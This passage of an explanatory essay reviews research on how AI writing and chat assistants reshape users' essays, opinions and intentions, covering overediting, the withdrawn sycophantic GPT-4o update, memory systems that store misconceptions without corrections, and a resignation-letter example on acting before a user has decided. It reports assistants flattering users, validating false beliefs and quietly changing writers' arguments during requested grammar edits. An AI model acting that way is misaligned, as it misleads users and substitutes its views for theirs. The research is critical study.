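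People were randomly given access to the model but chose how much to use it, so the model may not have caused the neutrality. Suppose 40 percent of people have no firm view about money and would write a neutral essay with or without help. That is 22 of the 55 people with access. If 18 of those 22 let the model do the writing, along with 9 of the 33 who do have a view, then 18 of the 27 heavy users write neutral essays. That is 67 percent, two thirds higher than the control group's 40 percent, although the model has changed nobody's conclusion. Comparing all 55 people with all 45 in the control group would show this, because both groups would be 40 percent neutral. The test that Abdulhai and colleagues report compares only the heavy users with the control group.

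The questionnaire before the essay asked about AI and writing habits but not about money and happiness, so we can't tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented its author's views. The loss of voice is better evidence that the essays reflected their writers poorly, because the writers reported it themselves.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

The second part of the study started from finished drafts of opinion pieces on self-driving cars, which 86 university students had written in 2021. Each student had then received comments from an expert and revised the piece themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions: revise the essay generally, make a "minimal" edit, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. The students' own revisions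 show how the students used the same comments.

The students made small changes and kept most of their vocabulary. The models changed much more, including in the "minimal" condition, where they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. That condition's name is misleading, because the prompt told the models to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which limits the essay's length but not the amount of change. The grammar instruction comes closer to a request to change as little as possible.

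### Measuring a change of meaning

The researchers used sentence embeddings to measure how far each revision moved from the draft. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The distance between two lists therefore estimates how much the texts differ in meaning.

Measured with one embedding model, grammar edits made without the expert's comments shifted the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. Edits made with the comments shifted them about three times as far, by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so these models had partly conflicting instructions. On a second embedding model, which has a different scale, Claude's "minimal" edits moved the essays by 0.225, more than its expansions did (0.199).

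All three models moved the essays in much the same direction, to a region where none of the students' essays lay. If 86 equally large edits had gone in random directions, they would mostly have cancelled out, leaving an average shift of about 1/√86, or 11 percent, of a single edit. The common direction means that the models were changing the essays systematically. Those changes could still be improvements, since correcting a mistake that every student made would also move all the essays the same way. But the students, who had the same kind of expert help, moved their essays in many directions when they revised them.

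An embedding can't show whether the systematic change was in opinion or style. Imagine one with only three numbers, for topic, formality and verdict on self-driving cars. A casual essay against the cars might be (0.9, 0.2, −0.1). Making it formal moves it 0.4, to (0.9, 0.6, −0.1), while reversing its verdict moves it only 0.2, to (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). Real embeddings have no such labels, but they have a similar weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that they mainly reflect topic, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same problem and connects it with hedging (words such as "perhaps").

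Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same embedding model. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three newer models revise 300 personal stories. The rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with the originals, where 1 is the maximum and random pairs of texts scored 0.22. Van Nuenen took this to confirm that the rewrites changed mainly the style, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues took the shifts they found as evidence that the meaning had changed. Rewrites can stay much closer to their originals than to any other text and still all drift in the same direction, so someone has to read a rewrite to find out whether the original writer would still agree with it.

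### A grammar edit that reversed a reason

One student concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to edit for grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison and gives a reason to adopt the cars, but the sentence still concludes that America may not be ready for them.

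The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that America would have to wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The student doubted that the cars were worth having, but in the edited essay they clearly are, and the only question is when they should arrive. No grammatical error in the student's sentence required any of these changes. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the distortion, whatever their perspective.

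Other edits are harder to judge. A second student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept the sentence when revising. In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini weakened the claim to "likely", limited it to "in the near term", and recommended continued testing. The student also cut a paragraph about the danger to disabled passengers in a crash, but the model kept that point and made it twice.

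Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models frequently change an essay's conclusion and push essays on this topic towards support for the cars. Their examples show that a request for better grammar can alter an argument. But the researchers don't count how many of the 86 conclusions changed, and GPT-5 mini's version of the second essay still opposed the cars.

### A common style, but no single bias in opinion

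The evidence that models push writers towards a common style is stronger. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all changed every feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent. One writer's "I can't stop crying", written about a break-up, became "I cannot stop crying". The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26 to 72 percent, and the narrators used fewer words such as "because" and more phrases that describe events in retrospect, from a distance. Stories that were already formal gained a few contractions, so the models seem to move both formal and informal writing towards the same level of formality.

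*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), offers two explanations. Models learn to predict the next word, which favours common phrasing, and later training on people's ratings reduces variety further. Van Nuenen's experiment can't separate these causes.

Models don't seem to push opinions in any one direction. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a position on each of 112 debate topics, had them write an argument for it, and then had the same model identify the position from the argument. GPT-5.4 correctly identified "agree strongly" 99.6 percent of the time but "agree" only 14.7 percent, and across models the moderate positions were usually identified correctly least often. Many were mistaken for extreme ones, whereas the heavy users' essays about money had tended to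 be neutral. Some of the errors came from reading the argument rather than writing it. Still, an assistant that turns "I'm mildly in favour" into a passionate appeal misrepresents the writer as much as one that removes the opinion.

Delegating a whole text may also change the criteria of judgement. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection program classified as written by a person and one that it classified as written by a model. The reviews classified as model-written gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the others, and were less likely to comment on how clearly a paper was written. Reviewers who delegate the work may differ from those who don't, which could explain some of the difference.

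### Instructions that reduce the change

Asking for restraint helps. Van Nuenen compared two requests to improve a story, the first while preserving its meaning and the second while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The table shows the average change in the 13 features, in standard deviations. The last column shows how often a program could match a rewrite from the first request to its original by style alone. Guessing would succeed 0.3 percent of the time.

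| Model | Preserve the meaning | Preserve the voice | Matched to its original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The second request reduced the average change by 32 percent, but it could also backfire. One writer had become worried about a stranger on a chat server. When told to preserve the writer's voice, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and said that the writer's later happiness was neither pride nor a sense of accomplishment, though the writer had mentioned neither feeling.

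Computer code allows a stricter test, because researchers can know the smallest correct edit. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short programs and asked models to fix them. One repair required changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 added 60. Across all models, unnecessary changes averaged 19.5% of a program's length. This fell to 13.1% when the models were also asked to keep as much of the original code as possible, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Among newer models, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to make smaller edits, and its unnecessary changes fell to 5.0% on kinds of bug it had not seen in training.

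Research on grammar correction has reached similar conclusions. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes overcorrection partly to the training that makes models fluent, and reports that further training on suitable examples can reduce it. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes earlier evidence that changing only the prompt's wording can shift a model between minimal correction and fluent rewriting. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes keeping only the edits in which the system has high confidence.

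Errors can add up when people use an assistant repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content over 20 interactions. The damage came from rare but severe errors rather than a steady loss of about 1.4 percent per interaction (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75), so a writer who checked only a few of the edits could easily miss it. None of these studies covers the newest models of late 2026, but the results with code suggest that restraint depends on how developers train a model and won't necessarily increase with ability.

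### Improvement or substitution

Writers often accept an assistant's changes because they think the new version says what they meant better. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people supply details for texts such as wedding vows and apologies, then edit a model's drafts until the texts sounded right. The edited texts were still closer in style, as measured by computer, to the model's writing than to the participants' own. But the participants thought these texts represented them as well as those they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 preferred to work this way in future.

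Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may overlook traces of the model's style, or that the computer may be measuring features that don't matter to them. If the second explanation is right, insisting on removing those traces would impose someone else's idea of how the writer should sound. The difference may also be exaggerated because the participants' own writing was for different tasks.

A writer's view may also develop during editing. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that people writing difficult emails often discovered what they wanted only as they revised. Their tool first asked about the relationship and purpose, and it reused people's preferences. In their study, 16 users rated its drafts 5.81 out of 7, against 4.31 for those of a standard assistant. The ratings show that users liked the drafts, but they don't show whether the drafts kept to what the users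 had originally meant.

Showing every change separately would make the endorsement test more reliable. The student who doubted the benefits of self-driving cars could then reject the edit that reversed a reason and keep the one that corrected a comma. Writers have an advantage here over a therapist's clients, because a marked-up draft shows both what the assistant removed and what it added. But a writer can't tell from a single draft that the assistant is making everyone else's essays sound the same.

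In another test, writers would record their conclusion, and how sure they are of it, before seeing any edits. Readers would then see either the original or the edited text and say what they thought the writer believed. If readers of the edited text identified the recorded view more often than readers of the original, the edit would have expressed that view better. If they identified it less often, the assistant would have substituted another view, even if the essay were more persuasive.

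Writers might still object that the edit helped them see what they really thought. To test this, researchers could randomly give half of them a more cautious version of their conclusion and the other half a more forceful one. Suppose 80 percent of each group said their version was what they had meant all along. At most 20 percent of writers would then reject the cautious version and at most 20 percent the forceful one, so at least 60 percent would have accepted whichever they saw. Their approval would be poor evidence that the assistant had found their meaning.

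## A chat assistant that adapts to its user

If people approve of whichever version of their own view an assistant offers them, training it on their approval may teach it to please them rather than understand them. This seems to be part of what went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People in small trials had liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

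Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering a user ahead of accuracy. It can occur even when an assistant understands the user, because the assistant may have an accurate record of their opinion but wrongly treat that opinion as evidence.

### Training, inference and memory

Training gives an assistant part of its user model, a general model of what people like, before any conversation starts. OpenAI describes taking a model that has learned from large amounts of text, training it on examples of good replies, and then using reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

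Developers select the assistant's behavior by choosing the training signals and how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply totals 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply scores higher when *w* exceeds one third, so raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 changes which reply the model learns to favor.

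However, human ratings don't always favour flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of ratings that developers use for training. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent. In another, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

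Developers also use language models as judges, and the judges' instructions can accidentally favour agreement. When the researchers asked a model to write criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that validated the user's views. They trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, which they chose as likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent when the training criteria favoured the opposite of each value.

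The assistant then draws on what the user writes in a conversation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and asked models to infer each student's political views from the record. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71 percent of the students, by their own judgement, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 percent. Users unintentionally select much of what the assistant can learn about them. Someone who uses it mainly for coursework gives it little evidence of their political views.

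Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many current assistants extract short statements about the user, store them as text, and give them to the model at the start of each new conversation. Other systems retrieve only the statements that seem relevant.

Suppose the woman who sat in her garden instead of ringing her sister tells an assistant about her evening. The assistant might store "Enjoys quiet evenings in the garden" but not her intention to call. If it does store "Hasn't rung her sister", that note may still be there after she has rung. When she asks for help planning her Sunday, a search may retrieve the note about the garden but not the one about her sister. The omission becomes a distortion if the assistant then plans a Sunday that leaves no time for the call.

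Retrieval can also bring back too much. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems returned notes even when they were irrelevant to the question. Per word, models gave these notes more than twice as much attention as the question. (Attention is a number inside the model, and only a rough guide to what shapes its answer.) Adding memory lowered scores on the benchmark by 26 to 61 percent. The benchmark penalises only overuse, so it favours a model with no memory. MemOS, one of the systems that overused memory most, scored 77.9 on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations, compared with 48.7 for a simple search.

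### Whether the context has to be about the user

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Jain and colleagues tested whether memory made models more sycophantic when users asked for personal advice. Their method came from earlier research on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A second model checked whether each reply acknowledged any fault by the asker. When the models had a memory profile of one of the students, the rate of agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

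They also tested whether political explanations leaned towards the student's own views. The lean increased only when the model had inferred those views correctly, so a more accurate user model can produce a more slanted explanation.

Such results are hard to interpret because agreement is sometimes right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. They gave 14 models messages written for invented users and varied what came before each message.

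| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| The user's profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 points |

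A profile therefore has to match the user to have much effect, but personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from a different invented user. Some of their effect thus seems to come from personal talk in general rather than from what the model has learned about the user. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the student.

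The effect of a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. That range suggests that knowing about the user doesn't have to make a model sycophantic. Both the users and their messages were artificial, so the figures compare conditions but don't measure how often models agree with real users when they shouldn't.

### A misconception stored without its correction

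In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied the memory step by simulating conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief and an assistant politely corrects it. In one conversation, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine (uracil takes thymine's place in RNA). The researchers later asked a model a multiple-choice question on the same point, giving it either the full conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They defined sycophancy as the share of questions that the model got right without this context but, when given it, switched to the user's wrong answer.

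The paper tested three memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) with five models. Sycophancy was higher with the systems' notes than with the full conversation in 29 of 30 comparisons. The paper's summary puts the increase at up to 40%, but some detailed results show larger gaps. On moral questions, Kimi K2.5 gave in 16.2% of the time with the full conversation and 69.8% with Mem0's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. The changes were much smaller on science and medicine, such as from 1.5% to 4.3% for GPT-5.2 with Mem0.

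The scientific questions give clearer evidence of error than the moral ones, where "correct" means the answer that most people in an earlier survey would accept. In one moral question, a bully demands a boy's lunch money. The correct answer is that the boy should stand up to the bully, and the wrong one is that he should run away. The simulated user had said that it is safer to walk away, and the assistant had conceded that this can reduce the immediate risk. A model that recommends running away might therefore be following a reasonable value of the user's.

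Bensal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to extraction. The systems tend to keep fragments of what the user said and discard the assistant's replies, so the misconception survives without its correction. Several results support this:

- With Mem0, GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7 percent) or challenged it (42.1 percent).
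- If the user then admitted the mistake, it fell to 6.9 percent, because the correction was now in the user's own words.
- Replacing the notes with the full conversation, while keeping the surrounding prompt the same, lowered sycophancy on moral questions from 31.2 to 21.4 percent. A plainer prompt lowered it further, to 12.6 percent, so the presentation matters too.

They tried three fixes, all on Mem0. The first added a warning that the notes might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second made the system extract notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary of about the same length that recorded who had said what.

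| GPT-5.2 with | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's usual notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| A warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| The assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| A summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary did best, and given its length, the notes' brevity was not the main problem. But the summary has no way to reconcile old statements with new ones, so Bensal and colleagues expect it to get worse as conversations accumulate.

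The second repair made the model's answers more accurate but its record of the user less accurate. To get Mem0 to read the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled them as the user's. The notes then tended to combine the mistake and its correction into one confused opinion attributed to the user. By contrast, the note "Believes that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA" describes the user accurately and is misleading only when the model uses it to answer a question about DNA.

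### What people approve of and later regret

These tests use invented conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models classified and summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic or their actions conflict with their values. They define values as lasting principles, not passing preferences, and a judgement as inauthentic if it doesn't reflect the person's own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might, under pressure they don't notice, come to agree with an assistant that economic needs should come first. The researchers cite Carl Rogers to support their view that people have to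 discover their values for themselves.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, that potential exists when the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. Someone who keeps asking "Am I wrong?" and accepts every answer would count, even if they would have reached the same answers alone.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in those about software development (below 1 percent). Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of all conversations, and signs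 that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, for beliefs, value judgements and actions alike. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average where they showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values. This difference makes sense, because people don't object to a belief while they still think it is true. A thumbs-up is therefore a weak test of endorsement, yet OpenAI used it as one of the signals to train GPT-4o. The ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them, so they don't show that users would have preferred these replies to better ones.

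In about 50 instances, users regretted sending romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me". (The wording comes from model-written summaries and isn't an exact quote.) People in the essay experiment had also felt that heavily assisted writing was not in their own voice, but these messages had already reached someone and often damaged a relationship. The regrets were about actions, and the researchers found no confirmed case of an inauthentic value judgement in the main sample.

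Some may still have occurred, because each conversation was analysed alone, and someone who regretted a decision a month later would have had no reason to return and report it. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves or showed to a friend first, and the study has no such comparison group. Its classifications are also approximate, usually falling within one level of a human rating on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. The study is good evidence that people sometimes hand personal decisions to an assistant, but much weaker evidence of how often this leaves them worse off.

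### Guessing at motives

An assistant that records only what people say and do will miss why they do it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that tries to infer motives from screenshots of a person's computer use. A model first describes what the person did. It then looks for patterns and tensions among each day's observations, and finally among the conclusions from different days. One participant used a timer website while working, and the system concluded that this person turned to productivity tools only after tasks had piled up.

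Nine people used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate the motives the system inferred and the conclusions of an earlier system, which mostly reported facts. The inferred motives scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with so few raters that doesn't show the two systems were equally accurate.

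Twelve other people tried Dawn, an assistant that used the inferred motives to propose ways of helping. They rated its proposals better at meeting their underlying needs than those of an assistant that had information only about the task (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7). They rated both equally useful in the moment, at 4.87.

The participants also found errors. One said the conclusions could read as "dramatized", but also compared reading them to looking in a mirror. Another had used the computer during spring break, and the system mistook her holiday habits for her character. The system treated a third participant's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think this was bad. Still, the conclusion made him wonder whether he cooked too much.

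His case shows two reasons user models are hard to check. The system could not learn from screenshots how much he valued those evenings, just as no record of Sam's cake-eating can show whether he wants the cake. And once he had read the system's conclusion, his opinion of himself was no longer independent of it. Participants may also rate a statement as highly accurate only because it would fit almost anyone. The researchers could test this by mixing in conclusions about other participants, as Gulaya did with accounts of the wrong author.

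### Reading and correcting the notes

Personalisation can be useful without inferring hidden motives. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users, and proposes giving them more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Memory also saves people from repeating themselves. A vegetarian should not have to rule out meat every time they ask for recipes. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, memory sometimes misled models and sometimes corrected them. When the simulated user had been right, notes led models to answer correctly 38 to 43 percent of the scientific questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

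The warnings about memory also come partly from tests designed to make it fail. Pulipaka and colleagues report that 18 models had a median failure rate of 97 percent on questions where stored beliefs could cause sycophancy, and 53 percent where a memory from one part of the user's life could intrude on another. But they used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that caused trouble. They also included 100 questions where memory helps, so that a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring its notes.

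Because the notes are usually plain text, a product can show them to the user. The woman could then read "Enjoys quiet evenings in the garden" and add that she still means to ring her sister. She could also see whether the notes as a whole gave a lopsided picture of her. Sycophancy also fell sharply when simulated users admitted their mistakes, which suggests that memory systems respond well to corrections from the user.

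But users can correct only the errors they recognise. The person who is wrong about DNA would approve the note about adenine and uracil, since it states what they believe. Bensal and colleagues suggest storing both sides, so the note would also say that the assistant disagreed and why. Adding dates would help with notes that become outdated, and a label such as "for cooking only" could keep a preference out of conversations where it doesn't apply. None of this would let users inspect what a model learned in training, or what it infers from their tone during a conversation.

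Users could check for some of that influence by asking the same question with memory switched off, where the product allows it. The vegetarian benefits if memory changes the recipes, but if it changes the answer about DNA, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the user would need to look up the correct one.

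## A request made before the user knows what they want

Users can correct an assistant's notes only if they have something definite to compare the notes with. Suppose a teacher comes home from a bad staff meeting and types "Write my resignation letter". She may have accepted another job last week, or she may be angry and still wondering whether to leave. The assistant receives the same four words either way, but she has an intention for it to reflect only in the first case.

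### Two assumptions about the user

In *Intent Signal Theory*, Peng (2026) assumes that a user has a fixed goal before writing a prompt, and that a good reply serves that goal rather than the wording of the prompt. The prompt usually leaves out part of the goal. Peng measures this loss by giving each part of the goal a weight and adding up the weights of the parts left out. Suppose four things matter to Ruth: resigning (0.4), leaving on 31 August (0.3), thanking her department (0.2) and not mentioning the head teacher (0.1). Her request states only the first, so it loses 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 of her goal.

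A model can guess that a resignation letter should include some thanks, because most do, but it can't guess the date. Peng proves that no model can recover a detail that neither the prompt nor its training supplies, since processing a signal can't add information about its source. The theorem covers only a single exchange without memory, and its conclusion is very close to its premise. Still, Peng's experiments suggest that such losses are common and easy to miss. In English, 58.6 percent of replies got full marks from a language model judge for matching the user's goal but scored below 0.8 out of 1 on the user's specific details. In Chinese, 25.7 percent did.

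Peng also assumes that helping someone structure a request brings out their intent without creating any. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, take a different view. They argue that people often begin a task with a vague goal and work out what they want by thinking, sketching and making partial attempts. An assistant that treats the first prompt as a complete instruction can cut this short. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep while it floods the room. Jo and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

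- **Premature execution:** the assistant carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want.
- **False satisfaction:** the exchange feels successful at the time but works against the user's longer-term goals.
- **Anchoring:** an early suggestion becomes the reference point for the user's later thinking, even if other options are better.

All three could happen to Ruth. She might receive a polished letter before she has decided to leave, feel relieved, and spend the evening improving its second paragraph instead of asking herself whether she wants to leave.

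Jo and colleagues propose measuring anchoring by how closely the user's final text resembles the assistant's early suggestions. But this measure would also penalise an assistant that got the letter right first time. A better test would randomly give similar users different first drafts. If their final letters didn't depend on which draft they saw, they probably knew what they wanted, as Peng assumes. If the letters resembled the drafts, either the drafts had influenced what people wanted or people had settled for less than they wanted.

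### How far people construct their preferences

Older psychology experiments support the idea that people form some preferences only when asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students six pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the students, 127 (73 percent) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

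The students' choices imply one ranking and their prices the opposite, which is called a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear in 1979, but it persisted when people played for real money. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference in response to a question, so the form of the question affects the answer. If so, money may seem more important to Ruth when she is asked what salary would keep her in teaching than when she is asked to choose between staying and leaving.

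People can also fail to notice that they didn't get what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong face, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had picked wore none.

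The researchers called this choice blindness. It is a reason to be cautious about the endorsement test. Ruth could read in her draft that she wants "new challenges" and sincerely accept this as her reason, even though it had never occurred to her.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their behaviour by guessing a plausible cause. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

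These experiments don't show that people lack settled preferences. The bets were about equally good, the faces were unfamiliar and the stockings were identical, so participants had little reason to prefer one option to another. The students would presumably have preferred $4 to $1 however they were asked. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that his field had overstated how much people construct their preferences, and that people also have lasting tastes, which they may discover only by trying something. The people interviewed to build digital twins also repeated most of their answers when they retook a survey.

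Self-knowledge may also be better than the stocking experiment suggests. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each shopper saw only one arrangement, so none of them could have observed an effect that the researchers found by comparing many shoppers. Someone can also know what they want without knowing why. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but before showing some participants the wrong photograph, they interviewed them closely about how they had chosen. These participants noticed 80 percent of the swaps, compared with 33 percent for the others. The interview may only have fixed the chosen face in their memory, but the result gives some reason to think people can report their choices more reliably when someone helps them pay attention.

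### Uncertainty about an intention and weak commitment to it

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and distinguished three reasons why a request may leave a detail open. Ruth may know that she will leave on 31 August but not have said so, so the assistant can ask. She may not care whether the letter ends "Yours sincerely" or "Kind regards", so the assistant can pick either. Or she may not have thought about whether to give a reason, although she would care once she saw one on the page. In that case she has no answer yet for the assistant to ask for, and the exchange will help her form one.

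Ram and colleagues also separate how sure a system is about an intention from how committed the user is to it. An assistant that had read Ruth's messages all week could be 95 percent sure that she wants to resign, and be right, even though she was only considering it. Reading more messages might raise its confidence to 99 percent, but it wouldn't make her any more decided. As Bratman argued, even a strong desire doesn't settle what someone will do.

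Ram and colleagues found that the great majority of the systems they reviewed acted on whatever users expressed, without distinguishing firm intentions from tentative ones. They suggest that a system show a preview when the user probably intends an action but isn't strongly committed to it, and carry out the action only when the commitment is strong. Users could also mark a request as provisional. If Ruth wrote "Draft it, but I haven't decided", the assistant wouldn't have to infer her commitment from her mood.

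### Four ways to answer Ruth

| Policy | Reply | What it assumes | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | A complete letter | She has decided, and ordinary defaults suit her | The letter may turn a passing wish into a decision |
| Ask | "When is your last day, and do you want to give a reason?" | She knows the answers | It takes time, and the questions may miss the point |
| Offer alternatives | A brief letter, a warm letter and a request for shorter hours | She can judge the options and will recognise the right one | What she comes to want may depend on the list |
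| Help her think | "What happened today, and what would make you stay?" | She is undecided and wants help | It is slow and patronising if she has already decided |

Writing the letter at once is reasonable if Ruth can delete it, but much riskier if the assistant can also send it. In a since-replaced version of its guidelines, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Jo and colleagues frame the choice as minimising the expected loss from a wrong response plus λ times the burden of gathering more context, where λ reflects how much the designer wants to spare users from questions.

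Suppose λ is 1, a question uses up 1 unit of Ruth's patience, an unwanted draft does her 5 units of harm and an unwanted resignation does her 500. If there is a 10 percent chance that she hasn't decided, drafting without asking has an expected harm of 0.5, so the assistant should just write the draft. Sending without asking has an expected harm of 50, so the assistant should ask before sending. This assumes that one question would settle the matter and that designers can estimate these values, which Jo and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

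Questions also have to be relevant. Jo and colleagues examined two methods of training models to hold better conversations. CollabLLM scores a reply by how well a simulated conversation goes afterwards, and STaR-GATE trains a model to ask questions that reveal a user's preferences. The researchers wrote prompts about writing, personal advice and mathematics, and tried each with and without background on the user.

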